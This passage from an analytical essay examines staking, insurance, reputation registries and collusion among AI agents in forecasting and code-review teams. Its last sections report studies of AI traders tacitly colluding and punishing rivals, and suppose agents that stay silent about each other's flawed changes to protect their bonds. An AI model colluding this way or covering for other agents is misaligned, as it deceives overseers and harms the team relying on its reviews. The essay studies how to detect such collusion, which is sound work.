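| Llama 3 1B | −0.2 | −1.8 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3 3B | +2.1 | −1.6 | +9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.4 | −3.5 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | +3.9 | −1.6 | +17.0 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because they can follow the arguments but still have room to improve. This explanation fits the Qwen results but not the Llama results, where the 8B model's accuracy fell slightly and the 70B model's rose the most.

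Despite the name, neither side had any wealth to stake or lost anything by being wrong. One copy of a model tried to change another copy's estimate. The results therefore suggest that some models improve after reading objections to their answers, but they do not show whether betting helps.

Even the value of the objections is uncertain, because the models used much more computation before the last answer than before the first, and the study did not test models that reconsidered without an objection. The two GPT-OSS models, which reason at length before they answer, each lost accuracy on four of the five sets. Their reasoning may already have covered the objections.

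Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. They add that debate sometimes improved more on its own starting point, so the two methods may have had different baselines.

They credit the proposal to Cameron Holmes, apparently by mistake. AI Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* lists Hubinger as the author. The two names may have been mixed up because Holmes (2024) built a small version of it for a course, also without the training, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*.

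### Equal information, unequal computation

Different designs often give agents different information, as the market and the debates in Begin and colleagues' study did. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) avoided this by giving five designs the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the same tools. The agents forecast 100 Polymarket questions that settled after the model's training data ended. They could look up each market's details and past prices but couldn't search the web.

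| Design | How it works | Average squared error | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Research, then analysis, then a forecast | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Independent forecasts | Three agents forecast separately, and a program averages the results | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | One agent gives tasks to three specialists and combines their work | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
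| Debate | Three agents read one another's forecasts and revise | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Three agents revise until they nearly agree | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |
| Market price | Polymarket's price at least a day before settlement | 0.152 | – | – |

The ranking could be due to chance. None of the ten differences between pairs of designs was statistically significant, even before the researchers corrected for making ten comparisons. The differences in cost are much clearer. Debate cost more than twice as much as independent forecasts, with no sign that it was more accurate.

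One question about the price of oil shows how discussion can make forecasts worse. Polymarket traders gave the outcome that occurred a 59% chance, and the independent forecasts averaged 58%, but debate ended at 12% and consensus at 15%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov chose this example because the designs disagreed so much about it, so it doesn't show how often discussion has this effect.

The study also didn't test a single agent answering once, so we can't tell whether any group improved on one agent. No agent staked anything, so we can't tell whether staking would have helped either. The only staked forecast was the market price, which none of the designs beat. Traders could follow the news and the agents could not, so the comparison isn't fair. But the agents could already see the price, so failing to beat it means that they added nothing to it on average.

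### Ten bots and ten professionals

For an idea of how well a group of AI forecasters can do without wagers, the best reference point is a series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, and a formula compares the two teams:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of what happened)

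*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that is far from statistically significant (p = .935). If the professionals had given the actual outcome a 70% chance, a gap of that size would mean that the bots gave it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, equivalent to the bots giving the outcome 57% when the professionals gave it 70%.

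The bots reached this level with a simple way of combining forecasts. In the spring tournament, Metaculus picked the ten bots with the best scores on questions that the professionals didn't answer, then took the median of their forecasts on yes-or-no questions. No bot wagered anything, and all ten counted equally. The bots' makers did have an incentive, since they were competing for $50,000 in prizes.

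Choosing the right bots mattered more than having a lot of them. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, equivalent to a forecast of 62% against their 70%. In the spring, accuracy was about the same for teams of up to ten bots and declined for larger teams. Larger teams contain weaker forecasters and more shared errors, and the results don't separate the two effects. One bot maker tried to reduce shared errors by adding Grok to a group of other models because its forecasts were less correlated with theirs. The resulting bot finished 11th of 173 in the spring.

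The tournament can't show whether bots or people make better use of the same information, because the professionals had three days per question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' work. But it does set a useful standard for a staked group of bots to beat, which is the median forecast of ten bots with good records. That median takes almost no effort to calculate.

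### The missing experiment

In all these comparisons, either something else changed along with the stakes or there were no stakes. The market for coding tasks in *MarketBench* had the same problem.

A direct test would run the same models in two conditions that differ only in whether the agents wager. In both, ten agents from several model families would read the same evidence and give a probability for each question, with the same limit on tokens. Each agent would see its score after the question settled. In the wagering condition, each agent would also choose a wager from a balance that carried over, so a loss would limit its later wagers.

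Researchers could then measure two effects separately. If they averaged the forecasts with equal weights in both conditions, any difference in accuracy would come from what the agents said. They could then weight the staked forecasts by wager size and compare this with weighting by past scores or stated confidence. If weighting by wager size did no better, they could leave out the betting.

To show whether stakes keep agents honest, the experiment would also need to give some agents a reason to exaggerate, such as a bonus whenever the team accepted their proposal. If agents' balances existed only in the conversation, the experiment would test only the effect of describing a stake in the prompt, so two more conditions should train the agents, one on their winnings and the other on their scores. Bonds need a separate version of the experiment, in which researchers vary the bond's size and count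 both the careless objections it prevents and the serious warnings it suppresses.

The test would need far more than 100 questions. From their results, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm differences as large as those between consensus and the other designs, and about 2,500 for most of the smaller ones. At the price they paid for independent forecasts, running ten agents in two conditions on 2,500 questions would cost about $1,700, not counting the extra text for the wagers. It would probably be harder to find that many questions that settle within a few months and don't depend on one another.

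## Who bears an AI agent's losses

In that experiment, each agent would have a balance to lose. But an AI agent owns nothing, so its losses fall on something else, and where they fall determines whose behavior can change.

When an agent loses a bet made with its owner's money, the owner bears the loss. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes an experiment by other researchers in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. On Kalshi, every model lost between 16% and 30.8%. Losses like these give whoever supplied the money a reason to test the models, rewrite their instructions or stop trading.

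A loss can instead reduce the agent's influence or workload, which can improve the group's decisions even if nobody's behavior changes.

A loss changes the model itself only if it lowers a training reward. A team can arrange this only if it can train the model, which may not be possible when it rents the model from another company. For most AI agents, the owner therefore bears the loss.

### When an agent can't lose enough

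Suppose the agent that wrote a code change has a balance of $10. If the change works, the agent earns $100. If it fails, it does $100 of damage, but the agent can pay only $10 and the team pays the other $90.

Suppose a change earns an agent $100 if it works and causes a $100 loss if it fails, but the agent bears only $10 of that loss and the rest of the group bears $90. If the change has a 20% chance of working, the agent expects to gain $12 (0.2 × $100 − 0.8 × $10), while the group as a whole, including the agent, expects to lose $60 (0.2 × $100 − 0.8 × $100). The agent expects to gain from any such change with more than a 9.1% chance of working, but the group needs a chance above 50%. Economists call this problem limited liability.

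| Most the agent can lose | Lowest chance of success at which it gains |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1% |
| $10 | 9.1% |
| $50 | 33.3% |
| $100 | 50% |

An agent that has lost most of its balance therefore has more reason to gamble than one that has been doing well. Requiring $100 of collateral would fix this, but it would also exclude agents with good proposals and little money. Cutting the reward to $10 instead would also raise the threshold to 50%, but agents would then have less reason to do difficult work.

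An automated market maker collects the full price of a contract up front, so a trader can't leave it with an unpaid debt. But the price may lead the team to merge a bad change, and the damage can far exceed what the trader paid.

### Deposits, insurance and exclusion

In several recent proposals, the company that provides the agent pays the deposit. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant whose provider promises that the assistant will write only to people on a list. The provider deposits 1 ether, a cryptocurrency, and sets a payout of 0.1 ether for each successful claim, so the deposit covers ten of them.

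A user who thinks the agent broke the promise posts a bond and files a claim. The provider sends its log to an independent verifier, which runs a program to check it. If the program finds a violation, the user gets the payout and the bond back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. The provider loses automatically if it doesn't produce the log within three days, or if the log doesn't match the digital fingerprints recorded while the agent was working.

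On three existing sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. It missed many of the others because the agents recorded users' permission only in ordinary conversation, which the system couldn't read. When Hua and colleagues made the agents record permissions and actions in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

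False positives could cost a provider more than real violations do. If one run in 20 contains a violation and 6.7% of clean runs trigger a false alarm, then in 1,000 runs the original system would catch about 32 real violations and report 64 false ones. A user who filed a claim after every run would win nearly 10% of the time and profit unless the bond exceeded about a tenth of the payout.

The deposit gives the provider a reason to build a safer agent, but only for promises that a program can check, such as "never email anyone outside this list" rather than "review this code carefully". The design also assumes that the provider installs the recording software honestly.

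*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the protection to what the user could lose. For a report or a set of slides, a third party holds the fee until the agent delivers. For a job such as trading, where the agent needs the user's money before anyone can judge the result, an insurer charges a premium, may require collateral from the provider, and compensates the user if the job fails. The paper compares this to the performance bond that protects a construction contractor's client. Its evidence so far comes from simulations.

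Insurance pays for losses larger than an agent's deposit. But if the premium stays the same whatever the agent does, the owner has less reason to prevent losses, so the insurer needs to charge careless owners more or make them pay the first part of each loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the company that can best observe an agent's behavior can price the risk accurately and step in to reduce it.

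*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes making an agent's human sponsor liable at first, then gradually relying more on insurance and on cryptocurrency that the agent has staked. It warns that fully liable sponsors might control their agents too tightly. Tight control could be an advantage, though, for agents that make decisions for a group. If no person can change or stop an agent after it forfeits a deposit, the money may compensate the victim but has no deterrent effect.

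*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could forfeit computing time instead. This would at least limit how much work a bad agent can do. The paper leaves the detailed design to later research.

A team can also exclude an agent that performs badly. If the agent's owner expected to earn $500 from its future work, exclusion is a much bigger penalty than losing a $10 deposit, and the owner doesn't have to put up any money in advance. But exclusion has no effect on an owner who can register the same agent again under a new name.

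### New names and multiple names

An owner with many agents can also manufacture a good record. Suppose someone registers 32 agents and has each give a different one of the 32 possible sets of answers to five yes-or-no questions. One agent will get all five right, and the owner can abandon the other 31 and advertise that agent's perfect record.

ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, has made identities like these easy to create since it went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, a second collects feedback from its clients, and a third is for independent checks of its work. According to *Web3 x AI Agents*, 321,100 addresses had made 530,266 registrations by September 1. Some addresses had registered many agents, and other patterns suggested one operator using many addresses.

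*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on three blockchains up to May 13. Only 3% of the agents registered on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service.

The feedback was even less useful. At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a task. Owners were barred from rating their own agents but could do so from another address. For the typical agent with ratings on a 100-point scale, one extra perfect rating could raise its average to 90. Submitting that rating cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

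Xiong and colleagues traced where reviewers' addresses first received money, and flagged groups that shared a source. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. The true proportion of fake reviewers may be lower, because unrelated people can share a source, for example if they use the same exchange. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing. Without the flagged reviews, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have had no feedback.

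Even an accurate record may describe a different agent from the one now using it. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the owner can also replace the model behind it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore argues that an identity should include the operator, the model or software version, the agent's permissions and evidence of its past behavior. A team could then start a new record whenever the model changes.

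Giving newcomers no influence until they have a record, or charging them a deposit, makes new names less useful to an attacker but also makes it harder for honest newcomers to join. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits how much honest agents can lose to an attacker, however many names the attacker uses.

In their system, each agent sets a dollar limit on how much it trusts particular other agents. A payment can go through only if a chain of these trust links, each with enough of its limit unused, connects the payer to the recipient. Suppose two honest agents have each extended $10 of trust to agents run by an attacker. Honest agents can then have at most $20 at risk with the attacker, however many agents it runs. Good feedback after a payment frees the trust it used for another payment, while bad feedback uses up that trust permanently.

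The limit depends on an initial set of agents that everyone assumes are honest, and a new provider has to pay one of them for its first link. The limit also doesn't show whether an agent is competent. For a team, the equivalent would be to give each owner a fixed amount of influence to divide among its agents, so that an owner gains nothing by registering more of them.

### A public record of forecasts

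Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's platform, Foresight Arena, bases an agent's record on outcomes instead of reviews. Agents with ERC-8004 identities forecast questions from Polymarket. Each agent first submits an encrypted fingerprint of its forecasts and reveals the forecasts after the deadline, so no agent can copy another or change its answers later.

The platform scores each forecast's squared error, then compares it with the error of Polymarket's price at the deadline:

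Alpha Score = market's squared error − agent's squared error

If the market price implies a 60% chance, an agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, which is the market's squared error minus its own. An agent that copies the market scores zero. Like the Brier score, this score rewards honest forecasting. It measures what an agent's forecast adds to the market price, separately from how much the agent bets or when it trades.

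From January to April 2026, five language models and a program that guessed at random each forecast about 350 questions.

| Agent | Average Alpha Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.0049 | 0.0036 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.0041 | 0.0037 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.0034 | 0.0035 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.0015 | 0.0017 |
| GLM-4.7 | −0.0077 | 0.0038 |
| Random guesses | −0.1390 | 0.0192 |

No model was significantly better than the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that confirming an advantage of 0.01, twice the size of Claude's, would typically take about 1,400 forecasts.

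The agents staked nothing, so the results don't show what a stake would do. To guard against fake identities, the platform accepts only one set of forecasts per agent per round, but one person can still register many agents. Suppose someone registered 100 agents that each forecast 6 percentage points above or below the market price, picking the direction at random. On average they would score −0.0036, but after 350 questions the luckiest would probably score about +0.0036, slightly better than Gemini. With 1,000 agents, the luckiest would probably beat every model in the table. Anyone who relies on an agent's record therefore needs to know how many agents its owner registered.

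### When money stands in for knowledge

Stakes can also give an agent more influence just because its owner is rich. Suppose one owner has $10,000 and an agent that puts the chance that a code change is safe at 40%. Another owner has $100 and an agent that has studied the code and puts the chance at 90%. If both owners stake everything and the team weights the forecasts by stake, the combined forecast is 40.5%.

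The team could cap stakes or give everyone an equal budget of play money. The table shows the combined forecast under each rule and what happens if the rich owner registers ten agents with the same opinion.

| Rule | Rich owner runs one agent | Rich owner runs ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| At most $100 per agent | 65% | 44.5% |
| 100 play tokens per agent | 65% | 44.5% |
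| 100 play tokens per owner | 65% | 65% |

A cap or an equal budget protects the group only if it applies to owners, so the team has to know who owns each agent.

A fixed cap stops a good forecaster from gaining influence as it wins, and PredictIt's experience suggests that a cap can also stop informed traders from correcting the price. A play-money balance can grow with a good record, but the team has to decide what happens when an agent runs out. Refilling the balance erases part of the agent's record, while refusing may exclude a good agent after a few unlucky bets.

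If a team runs all its own agents, equal play-money budgets seem best, because real deposits would only move money between the team's own accounts. In a market open to outsiders, real money can attract informed traders and pay for damage, but the team doesn't have to weight opinions by deposit size.

### Do learning traders collude?

Even with equal budgets and known owners, agents might learn to act together against the group. The best-known study of AI traders doing something similar is *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). It simulates a market in which several traders know what an asset is worth and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. The total includes random orders from other traders, so the market maker can't tell exactly what the informed traders know.

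If informed traders buy a lot, they push the price up and reduce their own profits. They would earn more as a group if they all traded cautiously, but each could earn more by trading aggressively while the others hold back. The traders were simple learning programs that tried different orders and repeated the ones that had paid well. Although they could not communicate, they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than competing traders would be expected to.

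Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. The first occurred when there were few random orders and prices were a poor guide to the asset's value. The programs learned to punish aggressive trading. If the price moved too far from its usual level, they all traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits.

In other conditions, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive order sometimes loses money because of the random orders. After a large loss, a program may stop placing such orders, so it never gets the further results that would show the loss was bad luck. A lucky win doesn't cause the same lasting mistake, because the program keeps placing that order until its average result becomes clear. As a result, the programs end up with cautious strategies over time.

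Under either kind of collusion, prices reveal less of what traders know, which would matter to anyone who uses them as forecasts. All the programs in the main experiments used the same learning method and settings. Dou and colleagues say this similarity helps both kinds of collusion but isn't essential.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because, according to the study, the traders had no agreement or intent. The objection is reasonable for the learning flaw, where no trader responds to what another does, but the prices are less informative whatever we call the behavior.

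If traders punish one another for competing, the operator needs to break up the arrangement, but if they only learned badly, better training could fix the problem. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to act aggressively for one period, and checked whether its rival responded differently from the rival in the original.

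No language model punished its rival in the trading market unless prompted to. Some models seemed to collude, but only because they placed similar orders whatever the size of the market. After training against copies of itself, one small model learned to order exactly the number its prompt gave as the asset's value. In one version of the market, its profits were about 15% above the competitive level, as high as a cartel would earn, but it placed the same orders when it traded alone.

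Tran and Yu did find punishment in a separate game where two firms set prices. GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's 10% price cut, although prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of its eight sessions. Other models wrote about price wars but never started one, so what agents write isn't reliable evidence of whether they collude. Tran and Yu trained only small models and tested few of the strongest, so more capable agents might behave differently.

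The number of competitors also matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of DeepSeek-R1 set prices with instructions to maximize long-run profit. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two copies, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. When one of two copies pursued only immediate profit, prices were 10% above that level. These figures measure prices, so they don't show whether the agents would have punished a rival that charged less.

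Mixing models is a less reliable defense against collusion. A large model paired with a smaller one still charged 21% more than the competitive price. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which used language models as both buyers and sellers, also found that mixed groups of sellers weren't always less likely to collude.

### What carries over to shared decisions

The traders in these markets profit at someone else's expense by holding back. Agents wagering on a shared decision usually can't do this. Under weighted-score wagering, for example, the payouts sum to zero, so the agents can't raise their combined profit by all betting less.

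With Hanson's automated market maker, traders earn less if they hold back. Suppose every trader knows that a change is safe, the price starts at 50%, and the liquidity parameter b is 100. Together they earn $68.31 by moving the price to 99%, but only $40.55 if they stop at 75%.

The learning flaw is more likely to carry over. An agent that learns from wins and losses could stop making bold but well-judged bets after a run of bad luck. Luo and colleagues' betting networks face less of this risk because they can work out their best bet in hindsight, even after a small wager. But they can't after a wager of zero, so a network that stopped betting on one kind of question would get no direct evidence that it should start again.

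Bonds could give agents a reason to stay silent about one another's mistakes. Suppose agents A and B each post a $100 bond and write a flawed change, and each notices the flaw in the other's. An agent loses its bond if an objection to its change succeeds, and the objector receives half of it. If both object, each loses $100 and gains $50. If both stay silent, neither loses anything, but the team merges two flawed changes.

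In a single round, each agent would still do better by objecting, whatever the other does. But if they review each other's work every week, A could stay silent as long as B does, and object to everything B writes once B objects. If the winner received the loser's whole bond, the two agents would lose nothing in total when one objects, though they might still protect each other if they earned a bonus for every merge. It would be safer to include reviewers that never submit changes, because other agents can't retaliate by objecting to their work.

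A team could use Tran and Yu's method to look for such an arrangement. The team would copy the group, force one agent in the copy to object to a flawed change, and check whether the change's author then objected to that agent's work more often than it did in the original group.
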